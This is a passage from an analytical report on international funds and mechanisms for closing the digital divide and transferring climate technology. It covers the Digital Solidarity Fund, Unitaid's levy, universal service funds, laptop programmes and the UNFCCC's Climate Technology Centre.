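Critics have blamed mismanagement. In *The Internet of Elsewhere* (2011), Cyrus Farivar calls the fund "woefully wasteful, or at least grossly mismanaged", and in October 2009 a site run by Radio France Internationale attributed the dissolution to bad management in a headline. Geiger, who worked at the UN's trade and development body, thought it was a mistake to create a private foundation in Geneva that paid Swiss salaries in Swiss francs. He wrote that the secretariat had spent heavily on administration and on publicising the one per cent, without much success.

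The complaint about costs is plausible for any fund this small. Tracey Naughton, who chaired the summit's media caucus, proposed spending no more than 10 per cent on staff, management and fundraising, according to Capdevila (2005), in *COMMUNICATIONS*. Ten per cent of 6 million euros over four years is 150,000 euros a year, which would not pay for much of an office in Geneva. The secretariat could stay within such a limit only if income grew, but raising more income meant spending money to persuade cities to adopt the clause.

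Waste explains why the fund's money achieved little, but it poorly explains why the fund raised so little. The big donors refused in 2003, before the fund had any money to waste, and almost all its income had arrived by November 2005. Mismanagement may have discouraged some cities from contributing after that. Without an audit, nobody can say how much money was lost, or whether the losses came mainly from fraud, extravagance or high fixed costs.

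Procurement law may also have discouraged cities from using the clause. Segond argued that the clause did not distort competition, because the tender stated it from the start and nobody could negotiate over it. His argument answers the worry that some bidders might be treated better than others, but leaves open whether a public buyer may demand a payment unrelated to what it is buying. The EU's 2004 procurement directive allowed buyers to set social conditions on how a contract was performed, if the conditions were announced in advance and compatible with other EU law. A payment towards telemedicine in Burundi has little to do with how a vendor delivers computers to Lyon, so a cautious city lawyer could easily have advised against the clause.

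Legal doubt would help explain why only one or two cities are known to have acted after 120 commitments. But no court appears to have ruled on the question, and there is little evidence that the law stopped anyone. It did not stop national governments from giving money directly, as France did.

The South Centre mainly blames the failure of the fund's promoters to win over most countries of the North, which bought the most ICT equipment and services. It also faults the unsystematic, non-binding way of raising money. The two explanations overlap, since a binding rule would have brought in buyers who stayed away, but they suggest different remedies. One or two large national governments could have rescued a voluntary clause if the main problem was that too few big buyers had joined. But if the problem was that the clause was voluntary, even those governments might have dropped it when budgets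 tightened by leaving it out of the next tender.

The fund's history supports the first explanation more directly, because no large buyer is known to have adopted the clause and then abandoned it. The second explanation matters more for new proposals. For instance, one of the UN Secretary-General's options for financing AI capacity is a voluntary contribution of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of technology platforms' transactions, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

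### A compulsory levy from the same years

In 2006 France introduced a levy on airline tickets and used it to finance Unitaid, a new international body that helps lower the price of medicines and tests for poorer countries. Every passenger who boards a plane in France has to pay, whatever their nationality or airline. The rates set in 2025 range from 7.40 euros for the cheapest economy ticket to 120 euros for the most expensive business or first-class ticket. The levy raised 373 million euros in 2023, of which 210 million went to international causes and the rest to the general budget. These figures come from *Global Solidarity Levies in Real Life* (2025), a report by Friends of the Global Fund Europe, which campaigns for such levies.

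By the end of 2024 Unitaid had received 2,849 million dollars from French levies (the ticket levy and possibly a tax on share purchases that France added in 2012). That is about 150 million dollars a year, compared with roughly 1.6 million for the Digital Solidarity Fund. The one per cent clause would have had to cover 15 billion dollars of contracts every year to raise as much. On these numbers the levies supplied two-thirds of Unitaid's income. Friends of the Global Fund Europe also gives a figure of 47 per cent, probably because it divided France's 2 billion euros by a total in dollars.

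France allows an unusually close comparison because it paid into both funds under the same president, Jacques Chirac. It pledged 300,000 euros to the Digital Solidarity Fund and eventually gave Unitaid several thousand times as much. But the compulsory levy cannot explain all of the difference. Medicine for children with HIV may have appealed to French politicians more than computers did, and a country has to want to give a lot before it passes such a levy.

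The law made the levy durable. It survived under Chirac's three successors, and ending it would have required another act of parliament. Passengers could not opt out of the levy, whereas each city had to decide separately to adopt the clause, and a new mayor could drop it.

Copying France was voluntary, and few other governments did so on any scale. Friends of the Global Fund Europe describes France as the only country that sent part of such taxes directly to Unitaid and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Even in France, each new budget could change the arrangement. In 2025 parliament raised the levy on tickets but suspended the rule that reserved part of the proceeds for international causes, so Unitaid now has to compete with domestic spending for its share.

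## Money and equipment for internet access in poor countries

The governments that refused to finance the Digital Solidarity Fund said existing channels were sufficient, though they had been sending less and less money through them for a decade. *Good Practice Paper on ICTs for Economic Growth and Poverty Reduction* (Batchelor and Scott, 2005), written for the OECD, reports that rich countries' aid for ICT infrastructure fell from 1.2 billion dollars in 1991 to 194 million in 2002, a drop of 84 per cent.

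### Donors withdraw as companies arrive

Before the 1990s, the government of a poor country usually built the telephone network itself, using its own budget, the state telephone company's earnings, and loans or grants from abroad. Then many governments sold these companies and licensed competitors. According to the UN's Task Force on Financial Mechanisms (2005), tens of billions of dollars of private investment followed, and more than a billion people gained access to telephones, computers or the internet within about fifteen years. Donors and development banks saw less reason to pay for cables and exchanges, and moved towards advising governments on regulation and lending to private operators.

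Part of the fall in aid comes from how spending was classified. Donors had begun to pay for computers through health and education projects, and this spending was not counted as ICT infrastructure. The task force could not measure how much money had shifted in this way. But a clinic's budget does not normally cover a fibre cable to the next province, so donors did reduce their spending on networks.

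Donors also opposed a special fund on principle. Panos' *Dollar Divide, Digital Divide*, a 2005 briefing for journalists, summarises their argument that a poor country's government should decide how much of its aid to spend on ICT, which a special fund would prevent. Supporters of a fund replied that companies had already had ten years to close the gap and had favoured customers who could pay. Negotiators at the information-society summit accepted something from each side. A draft reproduced by APCNews recognises that donors were "redirecting public resources to other development objectives" and says that market forces alone could not bring developing countries fully into the market.

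Development banks did not fill the funding gap. Zibi (2018), in *Multilateral Development Banks' Investments in the ICT Sector*, examined about 7,000 projects in low- and middle-income countries, where nine banks had put 525 billion dollars into development projects between 2012 and 2016. About 1 per cent of that money went to projects that targeted ICT or had it as a main component. GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide* puts this share at about 5 billion dollars. The count excludes projects in which ICT was a minor component, such as building a school and buying computers for it. Official development finance also drew in 50 billion dollars a year from private investors in 2018–20, but according to Chatham House only 0.7 billion of that went to ICT.

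These sums are small compared with what is needed. In 2020 the ITU estimated that bringing broadband to everyone by 2030 would cost 428 billion dollars, of which governments and other public bodies should supply a quarter. That is almost 11 billion dollars of public money a year, while the nine banks had been committing about 1 billion.

A low share for ICT would not matter if a little public encouragement were enough to get private companies to build everywhere. This encouragement usually takes the form of blended finance, in which public money absorbs part of an investor's risk. In 2005 the task force reported that the World Bank Group's support for private ICT companies brought in more than five times as much private investment. But a session at the WSIS Forum's *Sustainable financing for digital development* (2026) concluded that blended finance had largely failed, because public money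 had mostly attracted more public money. Both findings may be right. Operators in 2005 were competing for profitable cities and might have built there with less help. In the places still unconnected in 2026, a network loses money even after a subsidy.

The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, which pays for research, advice and project preparation, comes closest to a successor to the Digital Solidarity Fund. GISWatch reports that it has raised 50 million dollars since 2017, mostly from the aid budgets of rich countries. That is roughly eight times what the Digital Solidarity Fund raised. GISWatch also credits the partnership's work with helping to bring about more than 10 billion dollars of lending and investment. This figure is harder to interpret, because the World Bank would have made some of the loans without the partnership's studies, and borrowers have to repay them.

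Larger announcements have followed. The World Bank has committed 25 billion dollars to high-speed internet in Africa by 2030. The European Union's Global Gateway aims to mobilise 300 billion euros and a G7 partnership 600 billion dollars, though both totals also cover energy, transport and health. Both programmes are partly meant to counter China, which by one estimate had invested 79 billion dollars in digital projects abroad by 2018. GISWatch objects that most of this money helps established operators improve networks in cities.

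### Funds that collected and did not spend

Many developing countries also raise money at home, through universal service funds. Suppose a country's telephone companies earn 500 million dollars a year and must pay 1 per cent of that into the fund, which gives it 5 million dollars. The fund chooses 100 villages without a signal and asks operators how much subsidy they would need to build masts there and run them for ten years. One operator asks for 4 million dollars and another for 3.2 million, so the second wins. The fund pays it a third of the subsidy when they sign the contract and the rest as inspectors confirm that the masts work.

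Unlike the clause on which the Digital Solidarity Fund relied, this levy is compulsory, and it brings in money. More than sixty countries had started to set up such funds by 2005, and about 42 per cent of the ITU's member states reported having one in 2021. But much of the money has not been paid out. In 2013 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, studied 64 funds in its *Survey of Universal Service Funds* and estimated that they held more than 11 billion dollars they had not yet spent. More than a third of the funds had never paid out anything. The unspent money was over twice what the nine development banks committed to ICT between 2012 and 2016.

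The GSMA's members pay the levies and want them reduced, so the association had a reason to publicise unspent balances. But campaigners who wanted to keep the funds found the same problem. *Universal Service and Access Funds* (2018), by the Web Foundation and the Alliance for Affordable Internet, reported that 37 African countries had a fund and that about 408 million dollars was unspent across the continent. That is about 64 times the total the Digital Solidarity Fund raised. It recommended that governments spend the money on getting women online.

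A fund can have unspent money without having failed. If it pays in instalments, it will hold money for masts that are still under construction. But this cannot explain the balance of a fund that has never made a payment.

Spending a levy well is harder than collecting it, because it takes coverage maps, engineers, tender documents and inspectors as well as a law and a bank account. The task force warned in 2005 that the funds needed "substantial institutional and implementation capacity", and that most countries were only beginning to build it. Finance ministries may also prefer to leave the money unspent. Brazil began collecting 1 per cent of operators' revenue in 2001 and for most of the next two decades spent almost none of it on telecommunications, while the surplus helped the government meet its budget targets. The law also restricted the money to fixed telephone lines, just as Brazilians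 were switching to mobile phones.

Chile's fund did much better. The government set it up in 1994, financed it from the national budget and awarded subsidies to whichever company asked for least. *Closing the Gap in Access to Rural Communication* (Wellenius, 2002) reports that the fund brought public telephones to about 6,000 rural places, and that the share of Chileans without access to a telephone fell from 15 per cent in 1994 to 1 per cent in 2002. Chile already had competing companies and a capable regulator, which many of the countries with unspent funds lacked. The comparison suggests that an assured income is of little use without an organisation able to spend it. According to GISWatch, the UN's 2022 report on financing sustainable development raised the possibility of closing funds that are too hard to repair.

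### Partner2Connect and Giga

Partner2Connect, which the ITU runs with the office of the UN technology envoy, is a public register on which governments, companies and charities announce what they will do for digital access. It holds no money itself. The ITU set a target of 100 billion dollars in pledges by 2026, and the total passed 50 billion in 2024.

Nobody appears to have published an independently checked figure for how much of what was pledged has arrived, and the register does not provide one. GISWatch notes that the register has no mechanism to ensure that anyone keeps a pledge. It is also hard to tell how much of the pledged support is additional, since a mobile operator could enter a network upgrade that its board had already approved.

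Giga, a joint initiative of the ITU and the children's agency UNICEF, has the more concrete aim of connecting every school in the world to the internet (Inter-agency Task Force on Financing for Development, 2025). It hoped to mobilise 5 billion dollars. By its own count in 2023, it had mapped more than 2 million schools and helped to connect about 6,000. The gap is partly because many of the mapped schools already had a connection, but also because locating a school costs much less than bringing it a working line and paying the monthly bill.

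Giga's map of unconnected schools may be its more useful product. According to IT for Change's *Event Report* (2025), an ITU official argued at a meeting in December 2025 that development banks and companies would finance more schools if they could see where the unconnected ones were. This is plausible for schools near an existing cable, but less so for remote ones, where a company can already guess that it would lose money. GISWatch judges that Giga has "yet to show significant results".

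### A laptop for every child

Other programmes supplied equipment directly. The best known, One Laptop per Child, began in November 2005 at the same Tunis summit where the Digital Solidarity Fund made its public appeal. Nicholas Negroponte, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented a prototype of a rugged laptop that he hoped to sell to governments for 100 dollars. His organisation believed that children with their own computers would largely teach themselves. The laptop ended up costing nearer 200 dollars. Peru bought the most, about 850,000.

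In Peru, a lottery assigned some rural primary schools to receive laptops. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) compared these schools with similar ones that had not received laptops, using data collected from 319 schools after 15 months. Schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the comparison schools, and their pupils used computers much more, both in class and at home.

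Enrolment and scores in mathematics and language did not improve. Each laptop came with about 200 books, in a region where many families owned very few, yet children's reading habits did not change. The researchers did find gains of roughly 0.1 standard deviations on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. They equated this with five or six months of ordinary development, but in a revised version published in 2017 they called the evidence for these gains inconclusive.

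Because fifteen months may be too short for a new way of learning to take hold, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed 531 schools through ten years of government records. They found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. They found some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved through the grades more slowly. Children became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve.

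Negroponte's supporters might object that school tests do not measure the curiosity and independence the laptops were supposed to encourage. The reasoning tests partly address this objection, because they do not depend on the curriculum. A digital access programme could also fairly claim better computer skills as a benefit, but Peru could probably have taught those skills in shared computer rooms at a fraction of the cost.

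Factors other than the laptops themselves explain most of the result. Few of the schools had an internet connection. Teachers received some training, but the follow-up found that their digital skills did not improve and that they made little use of the technology in lessons. Only about 40 per cent of the children took their laptops home. By the measures used for the invented compute programme described earlier, Peru delivered close to 100 per cent of the laptops but close to none of the intended learning.

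Computers can help poor children learn under other conditions. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied 619 pupils in Delhi, some of whom won free places at after-school centres. The centres' software adjusted its questions to each child's level, and staff taught small groups alongside it. After four and a half months the winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.23 ahead in Hindi. The Delhi centres were in a city and the Peruvian schools were in remote villages, so the two trials do not cleanly compare methods. But they suggest that the hardware was not to blame for the results in Peru, since computers helped in Delhi when pupils also had suitable software and staff to support them.

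### Telecentres and other projects for underserved users

A telecentre is a shared room with computers and an internet connection, often in a village, where people pay a small fee or nothing. Donors liked the idea because one connection could serve hundreds of people. Many centres closed once the first grant ran out. Best and Kumar (2008), in *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters*, studied a network of village kiosks in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, most of which had closed within a few years. The kiosks that closed did not earn enough to cover their costs. Kiosks lasted longer if their owners already had computer training or employed a trained operator.

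There was demand for shared access despite the closures. *Connecting People for Development* (Sey, Coward and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of users of libraries, telecentres and commercial cybercafés in five countries, including Ghana and Bangladesh. More than half had first used a computer in such a place, and about a third had no other way to get online. But a survey of users covers only the places that stayed open and the people who found them worth visiting.

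*Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), an evaluation by the World Bank, covered about 4.2 billion dollars of the Bank's support for the ICT sector from 2003 to 2010. Only 30 per cent of the projects that aimed to extend access to poor or underserved users achieved that objective. The Bank's help with policy reform had a better record, and countries that received it opened their markets and widened access faster than countries that did not. Part of this difference may be because the countries that received help were already keener on reform.

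The 30 per cent figure is also an imperfect measure of whether people gained access. While officials were still preparing some of these projects, private companies put up masts in the same districts. A village payphone project can fail to meet its target because villagers have bought mobile phones and so already have access.

Rich countries' aid agencies knew fairly early what such projects tended to lack. Batchelor and Scott, who collected the agencies' experience in 2005, warned against "the provision of technology without capacity" and urged donors to match equipment to what its users could do with it. They recommended training, content from health or education specialists instead of ICT experts, and a plan for keeping a project going after its grant ended. The advice was sound but hard to follow. An aid agency can buy a thousand computers in one budget year and have a visible result,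 while electricity, repairs and a technician's wages are yearly costs that no project covers. Pledged computing power would need much the same local support.

### Mobile phones spread without a global fund

The spread of mobile phones is the strongest evidence against relying on technology-access funds. Developing countries had about 23 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2005 and about 92 by 2015, according to ITU statistics. Subscriptions overstate the number of users because many people own several SIM cards. Even so, no aid programme has brought a technology to so many people so quickly, and mobile operators expanded mostly to make money.

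Mobile phones avoided the difficulties that stopped laptops and telecentres. Someone without electricity at home could pay a shopkeeper to charge a phone. Market traders sold second-hand handsets and repaired broken ones. People needed no training to make a call, and they already had relatives and customers to ring. Prepaid credit let operators sell service in tiny amounts to people with irregular incomes and no bank account, so a poor village could still be worth serving.

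People found uses that no donor had planned. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as mobile coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. They began phoning ahead from their boats to find out which beach market had buyers. Before that, they threw away 5 to 8 per cent of the catch because they had landed it where there were no buyers. Afterwards, almost none was wasted, fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent, and consumers paid about 4 per cent less.

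Private companies led the growth in access, but governments had to end state monopolies, license competitors, allot radio frequencies and make the old telephone company connect its rivals' calls. The World Bank's *Financing Information and Communication Infrastructure Needs in the Developing World* (2005) argued that the growth would have been impossible without government action. Small grants sometimes helped too. M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, began with nearly a million pounds of British aid, which Vodafone matched. *The Long-run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) estimates that M-PESA lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty. Public money may therefore achieve more by removing an obstacle to a market than by buying the product.

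The donors who refused to create a global fund in 2003 can fairly cite this record. A fund for village payphones would have spent years on technology that companies were about to make obsolete. A promise of telephones made in 1995 would have lost most of its bargaining value by 2010.

Internet access has spread much less evenly than phone service. It reaches 94 per cent of people in high-income economies and only 23 per cent in low-income ones, according to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, or AIIB (2026). In rural areas, operators typically sell capped mobile data at prices most residents cannot afford, according to GISWatch. A South African official said at the December 2025 meeting that the mobile market had overtaken her country's universal service fund but had not produced meaningful connectivity, meaning a connection good and cheap enough to be useful.

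Some people without internet access live where there is no network, while others have a signal but can't afford a device or data, or don't know how to use them. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group measured both groups for 4G mobile networks. In one developing region, 94 per cent of people had coverage but only 56 per cent used it. In Africa, the gap between coverage and use was only about 10 percentage points, mainly because coverage was so low, and only about a third of people used 4G or something equivalent. More masts would help many people in Africa but very few in the other region, where the money would be better spent on cheaper devices, cheaper data or training.

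GISWatch favours community networks, which local people own and run. These networks cost less to run because they don't need to make a profit for outside shareholders and residents can put up masts and collect fees themselves, but they still need outside money to start. The case for them is strongest in small villages that no company wants to serve. However, they remain few and small, and their main advocates include APC, which publishes GISWatch, so there is little evidence yet on how they would perform across a whole country.

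Poor governments would struggle to pay on their own to connect the people who are still offline. Speakers at the 2026 WSIS Forum put Kenya's external debt payments at 45 times the budget for its ICT sector, and Uganda's at 54 times its budget for digital transformation. They also pointed to domestic sources of money. Ghana's rules, for instance, allow certain institutional investors to put up to 25 per cent of their money into alternative assets, which can include infrastructure, but they have put in about 1 per cent. But a pension fund has to earn a return for its members, so it has the same reason as a telephone company to avoid the poorest villages.

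### The 2025 review and its task force

Countries resumed their dispute over a global fund at the United Nations in December 2025, when the General Assembly reviewed the twenty years since the information-society summits. The G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, asked for new financial mechanisms to pay for digital infrastructure and training. The United States opposed any new mechanism, and the European Union wanted better coordination and use of the existing ones, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The European position had hardly changed since 2003.

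The Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/80/173 by consensus on 17 December. The compromise is in paragraph 67, reproduced in the *WSIS+20 Review* by UNGIS, the UN agencies' coordinating group on the information society. In it, the Assembly invites the ITU to set up an internal task force within UNGIS to assess funding gaps and recommend ways to strengthen financial mechanisms for developing countries. The task force must report to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027 and do all its work "within existing resources".

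The paragraph invites the task force to monitor financial commitments for carrying out the review's outcomes. If the task force published what each donor had promised and what each had paid, it would add the kind of check that Partner2Connect lacks. But the paragraph does not require any government to provide its figures.

APC (2025) welcomed the task force but regretted that it would not explicitly include member states, financial institutions or other outside groups. The task force now includes some of these groups. UNGIS lists 29 members from 24 organisations, including two World Bank managers and an OECD deputy director. No national government has a seat, so the states that would have to pay have no part in the task force's discussion of how to raise the money. David Souter, an adviser to the review, is more forgiving in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*. He calls the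 resolution largely aspirational but says nothing more was feasible.

The task force has started slowly. In February 2026 UNGIS (2026) was still asking agencies to volunteer members. By the summer the task force formally existed but had not yet met, according to the WSIS Forum session. UNGIS's *Stronger Together* (2026), a notice for a September event, lists the task force's creation among the group's achievements but mentions no meeting. On 5 December 2026, almost a year after the resolution, the task force's web page showed its mandate and members but no meetings, drafts or findings. It may have met privately, since it is an internal body. The 2004 task force on the same subject finished its work in about two months.

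## Technology transfer under the climate treaties

Promises on climate technology have a firmer legal basis than those on internet access, which were mostly political declarations that governments could ignore without breaking the law. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), signed in 1992, made technology transfer a duty of rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added an article on the subject. Yet the main body for delivering these transfers, the Climate Technology Centre and Network, receives about $10 million a year. Solar panels and batteries have spread through poorer countries mainly because Chinese factories made them cheap.

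### What the articles require

Under Article 4.5 of the convention, the countries in Annex II, which were the richer industrialised states of 1992, "shall take all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance, "as appropriate", other countries' access to environmentally sound technologies and know-how, or the transfer of them (UNFCCC, 2016). "Shall" makes this a legal obligation, but a country can take steps without any technology arriving. "Practicable" and "as appropriate" leave each government to judge how much it can manage. Because the article allows access instead of transfer, a government could argue that helping a company sell its turbines abroad is enough. The article contains no sum, deadline or list of technologies against which anyone could measure a breach.

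Article 4.7 then links the two sides' duties. How far developing countries carry out their own commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties of their commitments" on finance and technology, as quoted by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. This condition favours the recipients, but a rich country can read "will depend" as a forecast that poor countries will do less if they get less help, while a poor country can read it as permission to stop if the help does not come.

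One option in a UNFCCC draft from 2000 called technology transfer and new finance "essential conditions" for developing countries to carry out their commitments. This option would have supported the second reading, but governments did not adopt it.

The Paris Agreement is vaguer about who must provide support. Under Article 10.6, "Support, including financial support, shall be provided to developing country Parties". The word "shall" makes this binding, but the sentence does not name a provider, so no particular country owes the support. In 2015 the African Group of Negotiators had proposed wording that named one, under which developed countries "shall provide support, including financial support". Developed countries do owe climate finance under Article 9.1, but they can meet that duty without spending anything on technology transfer.

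| Provision | Who has to act | Operative words | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 4.1(c) | All members | "shall" promote and cooperate | How much, and with whom |
| Convention, Article 4.5 | Annex II countries | "shall take all practicable steps" | Which steps, technologies and sums |
| Convention, Article 4.5, last sentence | Others able to help | "may also assist" | Whether to help at all |
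| Convention, Article 4.7 | Developing countries | "will depend on" | Whether a country that gets no help may stop |
| Paris, Article 10.2 | All members | "shall strengthen cooperative action" | What counts as stronger |
| Paris, Article 10.6 | Nobody in particular | "shall be provided" | Who pays |

### Technology that governments do not own

Companies owned most of the technology, from wind turbines to batteries, which limited what a government could do even if it wanted to go beyond Article 4.5. It could subsidise exports or share the results of research it funded. It could also issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone use an invention without the owner's consent in return for a fee. But the licence is valid only in the country that issues it, so Germany cannot issue one for Kenya. It also gives a factory legal permission to make a product without the know-how to do so. This second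 limit would matter even more for AI, because companies protect the weights of their best models mainly by keeping them secret.

In the talks before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, developing countries proposed easier compulsory licensing, shared pools of patents, and a ban on patents for climate technology. The United States, the European Union and Japan resisted, arguing that companies would not invent or share technology without patent protection. The 2010 decision that created new technology bodies does not mention patents, and neither does the Paris Agreement.

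Some companies have refused to share technology on reasonable terms. *The Issue of Technology Transfer in the Context of the Montreal Protocol* (Watal, 2000) describes Indian companies that wanted to make HFC-134a, a coolant that does not harm the ozone layer. A foreign patent holder asked them for $25 million, or for either a majority stake in a joint venture or limits on exports. *Technology Acquisition and Innovation in the Developing World* (Lewis, 2007) found that leading wind turbine makers were reluctant to license designs to possible competitors in China and India. *Patents and Clean Energy*, a 2010 survey by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Patent Office and a trade research centre, found that more than half of the responding organisations had licensed nothing to developing countries in the previous three years.

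There is also good evidence that patents were seldom the main obstacle. Lewis reports that the Chinese and Indian turbine makers got their designs from smaller European firms instead, and Goldwind and Suzlon became large manufacturers that way. Barton (2007), in *Intellectual Property and Access to Clean Energy Technologies in Developing Countries*, found that the basic inventions in solar power, wind power and biofuels were mostly out of patent, and that competition among many companies kept any of them from charging very high royalties. Most of Africa had few clean-energy patents to infringe. *Patents and Clean Energy Technologies in Africa* (2013), by the European Patent Office and UNEP, found that inventors had filed less than 1 per cent of the world's clean-energy patent applications in Africa. A company in Malawi could legally have copied almost any of these inventions for sale at home,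 but it would have lacked engineers, suppliers and customers.

Stronger patent protection may even encourage transfer. *What Drives the International Transfer of Climate Change Mitigation Technologies?* (Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière, 2013) used data from 66 countries for 1990 to 2003 and found that fewer climate inventions flowed to countries with weak patent law. However, the study counts an invention as transferred when its owner files a patent in the second country, and owners file less where patents are worth less. The data would not include inventions copied without a patent.

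On this evidence, patents matter most for countries such as India and Brazil, which have companies able to use a licence, and for new products with few substitutes. For the poorest countries, a patent waiver would have been a small concession with little practical value.

### From needs assessments to a technology centre

Governments agreed more easily on assessing what developing countries needed. In a technology needs assessment, a government picks its most important sectors, ranks possible technologies by cost and benefit, identifies the barriers to using them and writes an action plan. An early UNFCCC text "urged" developed countries to support these assessments, a weaker verb than the one in the convention.

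An assessment is useful mainly if someone then pays for the measures in it. The Green Climate Fund, the largest fund serving the climate treaties, has paid for some of the assessments themselves. Countries completed 11 of the assessments it paid for in 2022, 4 in 2023, and 1 in each of the next two years, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), written by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The review attributes the decline to new rules at the fund and a change of strategy at UNEP.

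In 2010 governments created the Technology Mechanism, which has two bodies (CTCN 2025). The Technology Executive Committee studies policy and makes recommendations, but has no money for projects. The Climate Technology Centre and Network answers requests from developing countries. The Centre is a small secretariat under UNEP, and the Network is a list of 929 companies, universities and other organisations that can bid to do the work. About half of them are private businesses.

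The two bodies plan and report together more than they used to. But in 2025, six years after they began to develop a common system for monitoring results, they were still discussing it.

### What happens to a request

In a hypothetical case that follows the Centre's procedure, the electricity company of a small island state wants to replace diesel generators with solar panels and batteries.

1. The company takes its idea to the national designated entity, the government office that deals with the Centre, and the two write a request. Many of these offices have little money or staff for the job.
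2. The Centre checks the request against its priorities, which its board narrowed in 2024.
3. The Centre's staff and the country agree on a plan that sets out what experts will do.
4. Members of the Network bid for the work. The Centre pays the winner, so the island gets free advice but no cash. The usual limit is 250,000 dollars.
5. The experts measure the grid, estimate costs, draft rules for connecting private solar panels and train the company's staff.
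6. The island takes the study to the Green Climate Fund, a development bank or a private lender and asks for the money to build.

The Centre's work therefore produces a study and some trained people. Its 250,000 dollars would have paid for only about a third of a megawatt of solar power at average world prices in 2024. The money can still be well spent if the study leads to a 20-million-dollar project.

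The 2026 review found that few larger projects had won finance from the Green Climate Fund or the Global Environment Facility after the Centre's help, partly because those funds had their own changing priorities. One of its few examples is a project with the Kenya Commercial Bank, which obtained preparation money from the Green Climate Fund. The Centre also introduces companies to countries that may want their technology, but these contacts usually ended after the first meeting. A programme financed by the Adaptation Fund did better, supporting 25 pilot projects in 23 countries and helping innovators obtain 17 million dollars for expansion.

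Delays also weaken the studies. Procurement and staff shortages delayed some requests so long that the advice was no longer relevant when it arrived. At the end of 2025 the Centre had 54 projects in design and 62 under way, and it had completed 29 that year. At that rate it would need four years to finish the projects it had already started.

### A centre at half its planned size

When UNEP bid in 2012 to host the Centre, planners expected it to need about $100 million for its first five years. According to the review's accounts, the Centre received much less.

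| Year | Cash received, in million dollars |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 12.1 |
| 2022 | 14.2 |
| 2023 | 9.4 |
| 2024 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | 9.8 |
| Total | 50.2 |

The Centre's income averaged almost exactly 10 million dollars a year over those five years, half of what planners had in mind even before allowing for inflation. Contributions are voluntary and come from a small group of governments. Receipts fell by half in one year and doubled in the next, which made it hard for the Centre to hire with confidence. It completed 147 projects in the five years. Dividing its total income by that number gives about 340,000 dollars per project, including training, offices and everything else.

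The same accounts list 21 million dollars of "funds available" at the end of 2025, twice that year's income. This resembles the unspent balances of the universal service funds, but the figure probably includes money that donors had committed in signed agreements and not yet paid. The available funds rose by 12 million dollars in 2024, for example, although the Centre received less than 5 million in cash. Donors had also reserved about half of the 2025 total for particular purposes, so staff could not freely move that half to waiting requests.

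Independent reviewers have examined the Centre three times, in 2017, 2021 and 2026. UNFCCC's *Report on the second independent review of the effective implementation* (2021) already identified money as a problem, and its first recommendation was to raise more. By 2026 the Centre had a fundraising strategy and a dedicated fundraiser, but the third review still called the limited budget the Centre's central challenge. Staff turnover was high, interim directors had served for long periods, and UNEP's procedures were slow.

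The people who used the Centre were mostly satisfied. Government offices and recipients of help both rated it 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. But only 22 recipients completed the survey, and people may be generous about a free service they hope to use again. The Centre's help contributed to 68 policies, laws, plans and similar documents in 2025, against a target of 10. The number of people it trained rose from 889 in 2021 to 3,067 in 2025, but neither this figure nor the count of documents measures how much technology anyone installed.

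The Centre might answer that if it revisited projects a few years after they ended. The 2021 review recommended regular evaluations like this, but the Centre did not try out a follow-up form until 2025. Its staff cite a lack of money, while donors want clearer evidence of results before they give more. Some of the donors could resolve this at little cost by paying for the evaluations themselves.

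### How much technology moved

Researchers have better data on the Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It let rich countries meet part of their emission targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Its main purpose was cheap emission cuts, but a project that imported a turbine or a gas-capture system also transferred technology. Each developer had to file a public description of its project, so researchers could count the transfers reported in these filings.

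For *The Clean Development Mechanism and the International Diffusion of Technologies* (2008), Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière read the descriptions of 644 projects registered by May 2007. They found international technology transfer in 43 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 84 per cent of the expected emission cuts. The second figure is higher mainly because a few very large projects used imported equipment to destroy industrial gases. Most of the projects with transfer brought in skills as well as machines. Transfer was much more likely when the project belonged to a subsidiary of a rich-country company.

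In *Analysis of Technology Transfer in CDM Projects*, Seres, Haites and Murphy (2009) examined a larger sample of 3,296 registered and proposed projects and found that 36 per cent of them, accounting for 59 per cent of the emission cuts, claimed technology transfer. Both studies had to rely on what developers wrote, and nobody checked whether, for example, an engineer had come to train the operators.

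*Technology Transfer under the Clean Development Mechanism* (Das, 2011) looked more closely at what people learned. Of 1,000 projects, 265 involved transfer, and in nearly all of these local staff learned only to run and maintain the imported equipment, not to design or manufacture it. This may be enough for a village that wants electricity, but governments that asked for technology transfer in 1992 also hoped to build industries.

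A low share of projects that transfer technology can be a good sign. In a 2009 comparison of four countries, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found technology transfer in 68 per cent of projects in Mexico, 59 per cent in China, 40 per cent in Brazil and 12 per cent in India. Indian developers could often buy what they needed from Indian companies. A fund that measured its success by the volume of imported technology would count a country like India as a failure.

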